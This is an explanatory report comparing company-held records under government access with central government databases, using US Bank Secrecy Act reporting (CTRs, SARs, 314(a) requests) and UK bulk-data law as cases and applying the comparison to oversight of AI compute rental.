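# Company-held records with government access compared with central government databases, and what the comparison means for AI computing

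## What are the two models, and what separates them?

Banks, phone companies, airlines and cloud-computing firms record what their customers do, mostly to send bills and settle disputes. Governments want some of those records to trace laundered money, learn whom a suspect has been calling, or enforce export rules. They have two basic ways of getting them. A government can require companies to keep the records and ask for particular ones when it needs them, or it can require companies to send it the records and keep them in its own database.

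Under private retention with access on demand, a company has a legal duty to keep records about its customers for a set time, and the government can obtain particular records through a request or a legal order. If a woman pays 12,000 dollars in cash into her bank account, for example, the bank records her name, the account, the amount and the date, and must keep that entry for some years. If a detective later suspects her and gets an order, bank staff look up the account and give the police the entries the order covers. Other customers' records stay at the bank. In the US the police can use a subpoena for this, according to a country table in the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Business records*. Intelligence investigators can use a national security letter, a demand for certain records that the FBI can issue without a judge.

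A central database is a government-run store that receives records about everyone in a category, before any particular person is under investigation. Under this model, the government receives a record of the woman's Tuesday payment within a day or so, along with records of everyone else's payments. Her record is included simply because she has a bank account, and an official can look it up years later without the bank knowing.

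It is hard to say how broad a store has to be to fit this description. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study that the US intelligence director's office requested after the leaks about the National Security Agency (NSA), gives a working definition in which collection is "bulk" if a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets. The committee admitted that "significant" is vague, but preferred this wording to the White House's, which counted collection as "targeted" if the agency had filtered the data with some search term, even one as broad as "Syria". UK law similarly defines a "bulk personal dataset" as one in which most of the people are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the intelligence services. Neither definition depends on size, so a list of every crop-duster pilot in a country would be a central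 database even though it would be small.

Reports fall between the two models, because the company keeps the original record and the government stores a copy. A company must send a triggered report when an amount, a suspicion or a request sets off the duty, and a periodic report on a fixed schedule. The woman's 12,000 dollars would trigger a report in the US, where the Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to file a currency transaction report on cash transactions above a fixed amount. If the payment also looked like a possible crime, the bank would file a confidential suspicious activity report as well. Both reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A periodic report might be a quarterly file listing each account that took in more than 50,000 dollars.

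How close a report comes to either model depends on how much it covers. A quarterly file that listed every payment by every customer would amount to a central database updated every three months. A yearly total without names would leave the government knowing about as little as it does under private retention. The same applies to triggers. If banks had to report every cash payment above one dollar, the government would receive records of almost all cash payments.

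### Four choices

Choosing between the two models involves four decisions, which lawmakers in practice make separately: who stores the record, what triggers its transfer to the government, who runs the search, and who must approve it. A system can resemble private retention on one of these and a central database on another.

The difference in storage is the easiest to see. Article 16 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024), a law against money laundering, requires each member state to have an automated way to find out promptly who holds or controls a payment account. The state may build a central register or a central electronic retrieval system. With a register, the woman's name and account number are on file before anyone asks about her. With a retrieval system, they can stay at her bank until a query fetches them. The legislators evidently thought the two similar enough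 in effect to let each country choose.

The record holder need not be a company. The UK government's *Intelligence services' use of third party bulk personal datasets* (2025) is a code of practice for cases where an intelligence service searches data that somebody else holds. The holder may be a company or another government department, and one of the code's examples is a search of the government's own immigration data. Preventing intelligence services from holding records therefore doesn't prevent the state from holding them.

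The models also differ in what causes a record to pass from the company to the government. It can be an order about one person, a triggering event, a regular schedule, or a warrant that covers a whole population at once. For phone calls, British law provides for both extremes in one statute, the Investigatory Powers Act. Communications data can include both phone numbers, the time and duration of a call, and the location of the phone, as the UK government's *Notices regime code of practice* explains. A data retention notice requires the operator to keep the relevant part of this data. A bulk acquisition warrant, covered by the UK government's *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice* (2025), lets its holder obtain the data described in the warrant from the operator and then select records to examine.

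The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* also allows an intermediate approach, called "filtering arrangements". An officer with an authorisation for certain data can ask a minister's department to fetch it. The department may obtain a larger body of data, keep it temporarily while working out the answer, and pass on the result. The government therefore does hold records about bystanders, but briefly. Under the US committee's definition, data is collected only once an agency stores it for more than a few hours, so whether filtering counts as collection would depend partly on how long the department keeps the data. Filtering seems closer to access on demand, since each use starts with an authorisation for particular data.

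It matters who runs the search, even if the data never leaves the company's machines. When a bank clerk looks up a suspect's account, someone outside the government knows about the request, and the bank's lawyers can object if the order is too broad. The bank also learns that the person is under suspicion, which investigators may not like. When an official runs the search, no one outside the government sees the request. The UK code on data held by others makes this distinction. It applies when a member of an intelligence service examines the dataset electronically, in place, but not when a company employee searches it and reports back.

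The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Project on Systematic Government Access to Data Held by the Private Sector* uses "systematic access" to mean either a direct government connection to a company's systems or government access to large volumes of data, whether or not the company acts as an intermediary. The Center's country table, now old, includes an extreme case of direct connection, in which Brazil's communications agency had direct access to all the call metadata in the phone companies' databases. This would count as private retention because the companies stored the records, but for a Brazilian phone customer it is hard to see much difference from a central database. The table entry is only one line and doesn't show how often the agency looked at the data or under what rules.

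Approval is the last of the four, and it involves both who signs and what the signature covers. For data that others hold, the UK code requires one of the three intelligence chiefs to apply for the warrant and a cabinet minister, the Secretary of State, to issue it. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision first, except in urgent cases. That is a fairly high bar, but the warrant covers datasets rather than a person, and it can extend to datasets that did not exist when the minister signed it. Before applying, the service may also do an initial inspection, with no fixed time limit, to see whether the data is worth having.

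The NSA's store of American phone records was clearly a central database. According to the National Research Council, analysts could query it only with a reasonable and articulable suspicion that the target had links to a foreign terrorist organisation. That rule was stricter than those of many company-held systems, yet the database still held the call records of people whom nobody suspected of anything. Someone who hears only that "the companies keep the data" or that "the government has a database" has learned just one of the four answers.

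### Compute, and why a government might want to know who uses it

Compute, short for computing power, is the amount of calculation that a set of chips can do or has done. Training a large AI model, the stage in which it learns from data, may take thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks. Inference, which means running the finished model for its users, also takes compute. A data centre is a building full of such chips, with the power supply and cooling they need. A cloud provider rents out computing time in data centres over the internet, so a firm can train a model without owning any chips.

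A compute record is data about who owns, rents or uses AI computing hardware, and how much. Renting creates such records, much as the cash deposit did, because somebody opens the account and somebody pays an invoice that depends on how many chips ran and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues for using cloud providers as record keepers for policymakers. It claims that non-confidential information, which providers largely have already, can show both the type of a job (such as large-scale training or inference) and how much compute it has used. If that is right, a government could learn who is training very large models without reading anybody's data or code.

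Export control gives a more immediate reason. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that US rules stopped companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but that by the mid-2020s they could apparently rent time on the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, had earlier advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that reasoning.

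A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, changes that. It requires a licence from anyone who knows that covered chips are going to a data centre that provides a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The chips may stay in a friendly country, so the government now has to consider who the customer is. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which try to establish who a customer is and who controls it. This is a form of private retention, though BIS may not have thought of it as a choice between models.

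### Four tests

One of the three obvious tests is breach exposure, meaning how much a thief gets from one break-in and how many places there are to break into. Suppose a hundred banks hold a million customers' records each. A thief who breaks into one bank gets one per cent of the records but has a hundred banks to try, while a central store is a single target that holds all of them. The National Research Council made the same point about phone companies, and concluded that leaving data with several firms makes it both more and less secure. When a bank files a report, it keeps the original, so the copy is one more thing to steal.

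Oversight concerns whether anyone other than the searcher can find out who looked up what, and stop them. The committee thought lone insiders and misuse by the agency itself threatened privacy more than outside hackers did. It proposed putting the data behind a single access point that blocks forbidden queries and logs every query it receives, with people or software checking the log. It conceded that no technical barrier stops authorised people from misusing data they are entitled to see, so the only remaining protection is a good chance of getting caught. Firms that hold the records provide another safeguard, because they are separate from the agency and may have no reason to bend the rules for it.

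Cost includes storage, staff and delay, and who bears them. Answering government queries is outside a company's normal business, and the committee expected companies to be slow and clumsy at it, or unwilling to do it even for pay if customers objected. A central database shifts much of that burden to taxpayers, although companies still have to send the data.

The history of these systems shows that the comparison needs a fourth test, which is whether the system finds what it was built to find. A database can be secure, closely supervised and cheap, and still be full of wrong names. The central store has one real advantage on this test, because it keeps records of past activity. Nobody can record a payment or a call after learning that it mattered, and the National Research Council concluded that no software can fully substitute for bulk collection when the questions are about what a new suspect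 did earlier. Company-held records can partly fill the gap, but only if the firms still have them, which a retention duty is meant to ensure, and the agency can get them in time.

Following a chain of records is harder when private companies hold them. If the woman's 12,000 dollars goes on to a second bank and then a third, the detective has to learn about the second bank from the first and about the third from the second, while a central database could answer in one query. It is harder to say how often this matters, because the committee worked from three categories of unclassified examples, all about communications between people, and intelligence officials told it that the list was incomplete. The committee also noted that collecting more data doesn't guarantee that the data will contain what investigators are looking for.

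## How does the Bank Secrecy Act split records between banks and government?

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 uses both models. Banks keep most of the records, and the government keeps a large database of reports. Despite its name, the Act limits bank secrecy. Congress passed it after hearing that Americans were hiding income in foreign accounts that US investigators couldn't see into, and that some large US banks had stopped copying the cheques that passed through them.

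Congress told the Treasury to write rules that would produce highly useful reports, and let it set the reporting threshold. In 1972 the Treasury required banks to file a currency transaction report (CTR) on cash transactions above 10,000 dollars. In 1987 it told banks to add up a person's cash transactions over a day, because some customers were splitting deposits to stay under the limit. In 1992 Congress authorised suspicious activity reports (SARs). *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, shows that the 10,000-dollar threshold has never changed, while the list of firms that must file and the details they must give have both grown. Casinos and money-transfer firms now file alongside banks, and the CTR form has 57 fields, including fields for the customer's gender and occupation.

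In October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the Patriot Act, which ordered the Treasury to set minimum standards for checking who bank customers are. Since October 2003, a bank has had to get a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, usually a Social Security number, and verify that the person is real. The older rule required only a taxpayer number within 30 days, according to *Records Required To Be Maintained By Banks* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulations. A bank that tried and failed to get the number could keep a list of those customers instead.

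Since 2018 banks have also had to identify the beneficial owners of company customers, the people who ultimately own or control them. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026), these are everyone with a stake of at least 25 per cent, plus one person who runs the business. The bank must verify these people's identities, but it can usually take the customer's word that they own the company. In February 2026 FinCEN let banks stop repeating these checks every time an existing customer opens another account, and in November it proposed adding that change to the regulation.

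### What a bank must keep

A bank must keep the statements or ledgers that show every transaction in an account, the documents that establish who may sign for it, and most cheques and deposit slips above 100 dollars. Each slip must show how much of the deposit was cash. The bank need not keep some bulk items, such as payroll cheques from accounts that issue at least 100 cheques a month. For checking accounts, it must also keep the everyday paperwork needed to reconstruct the account.

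A separate rule covers payments of 3,000 dollars or more from one bank to another. Suppose the woman with the 12,000 dollars in cash also wires 4,500 dollars to a builder in another state. Her bank must record her name and address, the amount, the date, any instructions she gave and the identity of the builder's bank, along with the builder's name and account number if they came with the order. The builder's bank and any bank in between must keep the order they received. If she had made the payment in person at a bank where she had no account, staff would also have had to check her identity document and record its number.

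Her bank must be able to find this record by her name or her account number, but it may store the record however it likes. The builder's bank must likewise be able to find its record by his name. These two records let a detective follow the money from one bank to the next.

Banks must also keep records of transfers of more than $10,000 into or out of the country, and of loans above that amount unless real estate secures them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Records of Certain Extensions of Credit and Transfers*. In 2020, FinCEN proposed lowering the amount at which banks must collect and pass on identifying details for cross-border payments, and covering cryptocurrency. It withdrew the plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

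Section 1010.430 of the Treasury's regulations requires banks to keep all of these records for five years and store them so that staff can get at them "within a reasonable period of time", as reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of records and retention period*. What counts as reasonable depends on the type and age of the record, and the regulation gives no number of days.

The five-year retention period starts when the account closes for identification records and when the bank files the report for a SAR, according to Terms.Law's *BSA Recordkeeping Requirements Overview*, a guide for compliance staff. If a customer stays with one bank for thirty years, the bank must therefore keep her identification record for thirty-five years, but it may discard her first statements after five. Other laws can require longer periods, but an investigator who wants older records often depends on what the bank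 chose to keep.

### Who checks the banks

Nobody outside the bank sees most of these records until an investigator asks for them, so a bank could fail to keep them for years without anyone noticing. The main safeguard is inspections, which FinCEN has delegated to the agencies that already supervise banks and, for many other firms, to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

Each bank must have a compliance programme with internal controls, staff training, independent audits, a named officer in charge and procedures for identifying customers. Examiners typically read the bank's own audit first. They then pick a sample of accounts and transactions, and check that the records exist and that the bank filed the right reports. The number of reports also helps examiners, because a bank that has filed suspiciously few may have a weak programme.

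GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that regulators cited about 23 per cent of the banks they supervised for violations each fiscal year from 2015 to 2018. Only a small percentage of the violations involved the kind of weakness in a bank's whole programme that can oblige a regulator to take formal action.

FinCEN proposed new anti-money-laundering programme rules in April 2026. The rules would treat setting up a sound programme and carrying it out as separate questions, and would direct more of banks' effort towards risky customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). FinCEN would also have a larger role in supervising banks. Three bank regulators proposed matching rules, but the Federal Reserve did not join them, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing AML/CFT* (2026).

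FinCEN's rules for anti-money-laundering programmes were still a proposal in September 2026, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised advice on preparing for the final version. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) concludes that the rules would not change the programmes' basic structure. They would probably leave the split between bank records and government reports largely unchanged.

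### One account over a year

Suppose the woman opens her account in January and closes it in December. Most of what happens in between never leaves the bank.

| Month | Event | What the bank keeps | What reaches FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | She opens the account | Her name, date of birth, address and Social Security number, and how the bank checked them | Nothing |
| Every month | Her employer pays in 3,400 dollars | The statement entry and a record of the credit | Nothing |
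| February | She pays 1,400 dollars in rent by cheque | A copy of the cheque | Nothing |
| April | She wires 4,500 dollars to the builder | Her details, the amount, the date, her instructions and the receiving bank | Nothing |
| June | She pays in 12,000 dollars in cash | The deposit slip and a copy of the CTR | A CTR with her name, address, taxpayer number and the amount |
| August | She wires 15,000 dollars to a cousin in Portugal | A record of the transfer | Nothing |
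| October | She pays in 9,500 dollars in cash on each of three days | The deposit slips, and a copy of any SAR with its supporting papers | A SAR, if the bank suspects that she is avoiding a CTR |
| December | She closes the account | Her identification record, for five more years | Nothing |

The August transfer is larger than the June deposit and leaves the country, but the bank reports only the deposit to FinCEN because CTRs cover only cash. An investigator who wanted to know about the cousin would have to get that information from the bank.

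By December the bank might have several hundred entries about her, and FinCEN would have two reports at most. A customer who never handles large sums in cash and never looks suspicious would probably not appear in FinCEN's files.

### FinCEN's database

FinCEN receives only a small share of the records on any one account, but the total is large. In its *Year in Review* for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, FinCEN (2026) counted 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs, and smaller categories bring the total to nearly 29 million reports. Some come from outside financial firms. A car dealer who takes more than 10,000 dollars in cash has to report it, and people with more than 10,000 dollars in foreign accounts file their own reports.

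The CTRs come closest to a central database, because they cover everyone who moves more than 10,000 dollars in cash in a day, apart from some customers whom banks may exempt. Most of this cash is probably legitimate. GAO found that about 60 per cent of the CTRs filed over ten years involved a business, most often a food shop, restaurant or petrol station. SARs are more like tip-offs, because the bank needs a reason to file one, but they are still numerous. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a total of more than 47 million since 1996.

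Once an agency signs an agreement with FinCEN on the terms of use, its authorised staff can search all the reports in the database directly, without getting a new order for each person. In fiscal year 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies, including regulators and national security agencies, had access to FinCEN's search tool. FinCEN doesn't report the number of users in its latest review, but it counted more than 12,000 the year before (FinCEN, 2025).

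More than 85 per cent of federal law enforcement agencies had direct access to BSA reports, compared with 54 per cent of state agencies and 1 per cent of local ones, according to *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, American Banker's account of GAO's 2020 audit. Agencies without direct access can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search on their behalf.

Authorised users ran about 2.5 million searches with FinCEN's tool in 2025, about 4 per cent of the total. Certain federal agencies ran the other 61.4 million through what FinCEN calls integrated access, which lets them download the reports and combine them with their own data. Nine agencies had integrated access agreements in March 2023, according to GAO, including the FBI, the border agency and the IRS's criminal investigators. The 61.4 million searches look more like software checking names in bulk than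 people typing them in, though FinCEN does not break the figure down.

Agencies hold copies of the central database, and FinCEN does not track what they do with them. The agreements require each agency to keep its own log of who viewed which records.

Reports can also outlast the bank records behind them. Until FinCEN changed systems in June 2024, its policy was to keep CTRs accessible indefinitely, and its 2025 review gives no time limit for the new system. GAO found that in 2023 investigators were still opening CTRs from 2014, though they opened about four times as many from 2022. By 2023, a bank could lawfully have destroyed its own record of a 2014 deposit.

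### How much the reports help

Investigators use the database. In GAO's 2020 audit, more than 72 per cent of the staff surveyed at six federal agencies had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. Agencies searched the database for about 133,000 cases in 2018, up 31 per cent from 2014. GAO later surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies with direct access, and 60 per cent replied. It estimated that 96 per cent had used currency transaction reports since January 2021 and that 91 per cent considered them important to investigations or prosecutions.

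Yet agencies open only a small share of CTRs. Banks and other firms filed about 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and by the end of that period law enforcement had opened about 5.4 per cent through FinCEN's portal. GAO had full data on the agencies' internal systems only for 2023. Counting both those systems and the portal, agencies opened less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports in that year.

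These counts are rough because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once and read none of them, or read the main details on the results page without opening a report.

A low figure doesn't prove that the database is useless, since any store of past activity will hold many records that no one needs. A count of opened CTRs would also miss a benefit that officials described to GAO. Criminals who know the rule split their deposits to avoid a CTR, and banks notice the splitting and file SARs about it. Firms reported more than 900,000 such cases each year from 2019 to 2023.

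Based on the survey, an estimated 91 per cent of all agencies could have used bank records if there had been no CTRs, 51 per cent with similar efficiency and 40 per cent with less. For SARs, which FinCEN also holds, 64 per cent expected similar efficiency. These figures are agencies' guesses about a situation they have not faced, but they suggest that the central store of CTRs mainly saves time.

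IRS officials said that bank records may not identify the person who brings in cash on behalf of a business. That is a good reason to make banks record the name, but a weaker reason to make them send it to FinCEN, since they could keep it and supply it on request.

It is much harder to tell whether the reports change the outcome of cases. Nearly 89 per cent of the cases that the IRS's criminal investigators opened in fiscal year 2025 had at least one report about the main suspect, according to FinCEN. But a business owner under investigation for tax fraud may well handle a lot of cash, and would then have CTRs on file whether or not the reports helped the investigation.

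A better measure is the share of cases that began with a report, which was 11.7 per cent. About nine in ten of those began with a SAR. CTRs, which make up three quarters of the reports FinCEN receives, therefore started roughly 1 per cent of the cases. The FBI arrested 5,957 people in cases "tied to" reports in the same year, but this doesn't show how many it would have arrested without the reports.

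In a FinCEN survey of about 1,400 users, 91 per cent considered the data valuable. FinCEN warns that low response rates may limit the usefulness of the results, and GAO has judged FinCEN's earlier surveys unreliable.

The lack of evidence on outcomes dates back to at least 1986, when GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* found that the Treasury did not know how much agencies used the Act in their investigations and prosecutions. According to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found in 2022 that agencies still largely did not collect data on how reports filed under the Act affected cases. By early 2024, only an estimated 13 per cent of agencies were tracking their use of currency transaction reports (CTRs). Of the 23 agencies that explained to GAO how they tracked it, two recorded anything about results.

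## What should make a firm send a record to the government?

Currency transaction reports (CTRs) far outnumber suspicious activity reports (SARs) but start far fewer IRS investigations, probably because any large enough sum of cash triggers a CTR, while a SAR requires some suspicion. Under section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, a bank reports only when the government asks about someone by name. Depending on the type of report, the person who decides that a customer deserves attention is a Treasury official writing a rule for everyone, a bank employee looking at one account, or an investigator who already has a suspect.

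### Reporting by amount

A CTR doesn't require the bank to judge the customer. The bank only has to add up the day's cash, counting deposits and withdrawals separately. Software can apply that rule and an examiner can check it, but a criminal who knows the rule can avoid a report by keeping each day's total below the threshold, at $9,500 for example.

Structuring, or splitting cash transactions to stay below the reporting threshold, is a federal crime even if the money was legally obtained. The woman who deposited 9,500 dollars on three days in October may have avoided a routine form but prompted a suspicious activity report (SAR), which includes a written explanation of why she looks suspicious.

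Some people split cash transactions for innocent reasons. Bankers told GAO that customers who dislike giving personal details sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up, which to the bank looks much like laundering. FinCEN reported more than 500,000 SARs in 2023 about structuring below the CTR threshold, roughly one in nine of all SARs that year.

Inflation has made more transactions reportable without anyone deciding that they should be. The 10,000-dollar threshold of 1972 was equivalent to about 72,880 dollars in 2023. Annual filings rose from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023, though better software for adding up transactions probably explains part of the rise. GAO calculated that adjusting the threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 per cent in every year since 2014. Even a 20,000-dollar threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65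 per cent.

Investigators mostly want to keep the reporting threshold where it is. An estimated 76 per cent of the agencies in GAO's survey thought a higher threshold would hurt their work. Homeland Security investigators said that raising the threshold could make it harder to prove that a suspect knew about it. According to the IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), 46 per cent of the investigations its criminal branch opened that year had a main suspect with a currency transaction report (CTR) for less than 20,000 dollars.

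That figure shows that the smaller reports exist, but not that the cases depended on them. From 2020 to 2022, an average of only about 35 IRS cases a year began with a CTR of any size. In 2023, agencies opened about 3.4 per cent of CTRs above 50,000 dollars and 2.2 per cent of those below, so they look at large sums more often, but not by much. With a 20,000-dollar threshold, investigators would probably lose some useful background and few new cases.

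Even this simple rule requires some judgement. Banks may exempt certain low-risk customers, but large and regional banks told GAO that they seldom do, because exempting a customer takes more time and carries more compliance risk than filing. It is also hard to add up the day's cash when several people pay into one account. One large bank records the details of anyone who brings in 500 dollars or more, in case the day's total later passes 10,000 dollars, while three others wait until a single transaction passes 10,000.

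GAO asked 13 banks and credit unions which alternative would reduce their work most. Seven wanted to drop currency transaction reports and rely on suspicious activity reports. The other six wanted to send FinCEN every cash transaction without preparing a report. For those six, a full central database would be less work than a threshold because staff would not have to decide which transactions to report.

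### Where to draw the line

Treasury owed Congress a review of the thresholds by January 2022 but had not delivered it by September 2026. The STREAMLINE Act, a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025), would raise the 10,000-dollar threshold to 30,000 dollars and adjust it for inflation every five years. Orrick (2026) reports that Representative Warren Davidson and other lawmakers urged FinCEN in June 2026 to raise the CTR and SAR thresholds. *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reports that FinCEN's director told Congress in July that Treasury might raise them, although the proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programmes left them unchanged.

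In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department was working on higher reporting thresholds and on giving banks credit for how long they had known a customer. The general threshold for currency transaction reports was still 10,000 dollars then. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* quotes him presenting the changes as relief for community banks. If the threshold depended on how long a bank had known a customer, a launderer would have a reason to buy or borrow an old account.

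Near the Mexican border, FinCEN has instead lowered the reporting threshold. Under an order that runs from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027, money-transfer firms, cheque cashers and similar businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico must file CTRs on cash transactions of 1,000 dollars or more. The order covers named ZIP codes in eight counties, and FinCEN has renewed versions of it since early 2025, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). The lower threshold captures smaller sums, but customers can split transactions to stay under it, and FinCEN also encourages these firms to file SARs when customers seem to have done so.

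FinCEN proposed in 2020 to extend the 10,000-dollar reporting threshold to cryptocurrency transactions with people who hold their own digital wallets, but it dropped the proposal in October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Withdraws Proposed Unhosted Wallet and CVC Mixing Rules* (2026).

### Reporting by suspicion

eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when a transaction, or several together, involves at least 5,000 dollars and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that one of three grounds applies. The first is that the money comes from crime or the customer is trying to hide criminal money. The second is that the customer is trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, for example by structuring. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the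 customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after looking at the facts.

Under the words "has reason to suspect", a bank can break the rule by overlooking something that its own records should have made plain. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, also requires a SAR for a crime by a bank insider at any amount, and for other crimes of $25,000 or more even if the bank has no suspect.

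Suppose an employee recognises the pattern in the woman's deposits on 20 October. The bank then has 30 calendar days, until 19 November, to file. If it did not know who was responsible, it could take up to 30 more days to find out before filing. For something urgent, such as ongoing laundering, it must also phone the police or another law enforcement agency immediately.

Nobody at the bank may tell her about the report. If her husband's lawyer subpoenas it in a divorce, the bank must refuse to produce it or reveal that it exists, and must tell FinCEN about the request. The bank can still disclose the underlying material, such as the deposit slips, as long as nobody involved learns of the report. NASCUS's *Treasury and FinCEN Proposed Rules, Comment Letters, and Summaries* lists a joint statement that FinCEN and four other regulators issued in September 2026 on confidentiality when banks communicate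 with customers.

The law also protects the bank and its staff from liability for filing a SAR, or for not telling the customer about it. Filing gives investigators access to some of the bank's private records, because the bank must hand over its supporting papers to law enforcement agencies on request.

All of this gives a compliance officer a reason to file when in doubt. An unnecessary SAR takes some staff time, and the customer will probably never find out, but failing to file a required one can lead to a penalty. In their June letter, House members complained that current enforcement steers banks' effort into "liability mitigation" and away from finding actual risks. They were arguing for lighter rules, but the incentive they described follows from the regulation itself. Annual SAR filings rose from 4.3 million in fiscal year 2022 to 4.8 million in 2025, according to FinCEN's *Year in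 Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

The Cato Institute's *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank that criticises the Act, reports that banks most often file SARs because they are unsure where a customer got the money, or because a transaction fell below the CTR threshold. These reasons are better evidence of the reports' quality than the testimony's figures for terrorism (0.013 per cent of SARs) and human trafficking (0.04 per cent). Those crimes are rare, so low percentages don't show that the reports are poor.

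FinCEN's April 2026 proposal might reduce banks' incentive to file weak reports. FinCEN concedes that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction. Once a bank has set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve significant action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. Whether banks file fewer weak reports would depend on how examiners interpret that phrase.

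Reporting based on suspicion can catch activity that no fixed amount would, including wire transfers and small deposits that make no sense for an ordinary customer. It misses launderers whose accounts look normal and schemes that look odd only when several banks' records are compared. Section 314(b) of the Patriot Act lets financial institutions share information to find such schemes. More than 7,200 have registered, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports mentioned such sharing in fiscal year 2025, a little over one per cent of the total.

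### Why most alarms are false

Even a bank with good judgement would report many innocent people, because launderers are rare. Suppose launderers control 1,000 of 10 million accounts, and a monitoring system flags 80 per cent of their accounts and 1 per cent of everyone else's. It would flag 800 launderers' accounts and 99,990 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flags would be correct.

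In general, if *N* is the number of customers, *c* the number of real concern, *d* the share of those that the system detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are right is

*dc* / (*dc* + *f*(*N* − *c*)).

When there are few real targets, false alarms far outnumber correct flags, so catching more of the targets hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. If the system caught all 1,000 launderers, that share would rise only from 0.8 to 1 per cent. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

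The same arithmetic gives a different answer for AI computing. Suppose there are 10,000 large computing customers, five of them are of real concern, and the system is as accurate as the bank's. The table shows the results for both cases, at the original false-alarm rate and at a tenth of that rate.

| Customers | False-alarm rate | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
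|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million bank accounts | 1% | 800 | 99,990 | 0.8% |
| 10 million bank accounts | 0.1% | 800 | 9,999 | 7.4% |
| 10,000 computing customers | 1% | 4 | about 100 | 3.8% |
| 10,000 computing customers | 0.1% | 4 | about 10 | 29% |

At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, 96 per cent of the computing flags are still wrong, but there are only about 104 flags in total. If each flag takes an hour to check, one analyst could check them all in under three weeks, while the bank flags would keep about 50 analysts busy for a year.

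All of these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If only one of the 10,000 computing customers were of concern, the share of correct flags would fall to 0.8 per cent, the same as for the banks, because the proportion of real targets would be the same. The assumption that cloud providers would be as accurate as banks may also be generous, because banks have had decades of laundering cases to learn from and cloud providers have had far less practice at spotting dangerous customers. Even an 80 per cent detection rate would miss one of the five targets.

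The example also depends on a threshold, because someone has already decided which computing customers are "large", and that excludes almost everyone who rents a little computing time. BIS's limit of 12 million TPP is also based on an amount. A customer who spreads its work across several providers might never appear among the 10,000, much as a depositor can stay below the CTR threshold by using several banks.

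### Reporting on request

Under Section 314(a), the government names the suspect, so banks don't have to pick one out from millions of customers. A federal, state, local or eligible foreign agency sends FinCEN the name of a person or company and must certify that its investigation rests on credible evidence of terrorist financing or money laundering. In a laundering case, it must also certify that the matter is significant and that it could not find the information by ordinary means, according to FinCEN's *Requirement for Information Sharing Between Government Agencies and Financial Institutions*. FinCEN approves the request without involving a judge.

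Every two weeks FinCEN posts the new names on a secure website, with addresses and any other identifying details it has. Each institution searches its own files for accounts that each suspect held in the past 12 months and for other transactions in the past six months. It has two weeks to report a match by ticking a box next to the name. An institution that finds no match doesn't reply, according to FinCEN's (2025) fact sheet on the programme.

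In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN counted 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies, which went to 13,887 institutions. The institutions reported 64,259 matches, about nine for each name. If every institution searched for every name, they ran more than 95 million searches, of which roughly one in 1,500 produced a match and the rest gave the government no records.

These volumes are somewhat uncertain because FinCEN's estimate of the programme's paperwork uses different figures, an average of 116 requests a year over three years with about five names in each. FinCEN may be counting different things in the two documents, but it does not explain the difference.

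Banks need little judgement here beyond deciding whether a customer is the person on the list or only shares the name, though that can take work. In comments on the programme in late 2025, six organisations asked FinCEN to include more identifying details because common names produce false matches. FinCEN estimates that a search takes four minutes per name on average, but one credit union said a request, which covers several names, could take its staff one or two days.

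The request system finds only people whom investigators already suspect, and only under names they know, so it misses a launderer who uses a cousin's account or a newly formed company. A bank must usually keep account records for five years, but a 314(a) search covers only the past year. From a survey, GAO estimated that 66 per cent of agencies could have used 314(a) requests instead of CTRs, but only 25 per cent could have done so with similar efficiency.

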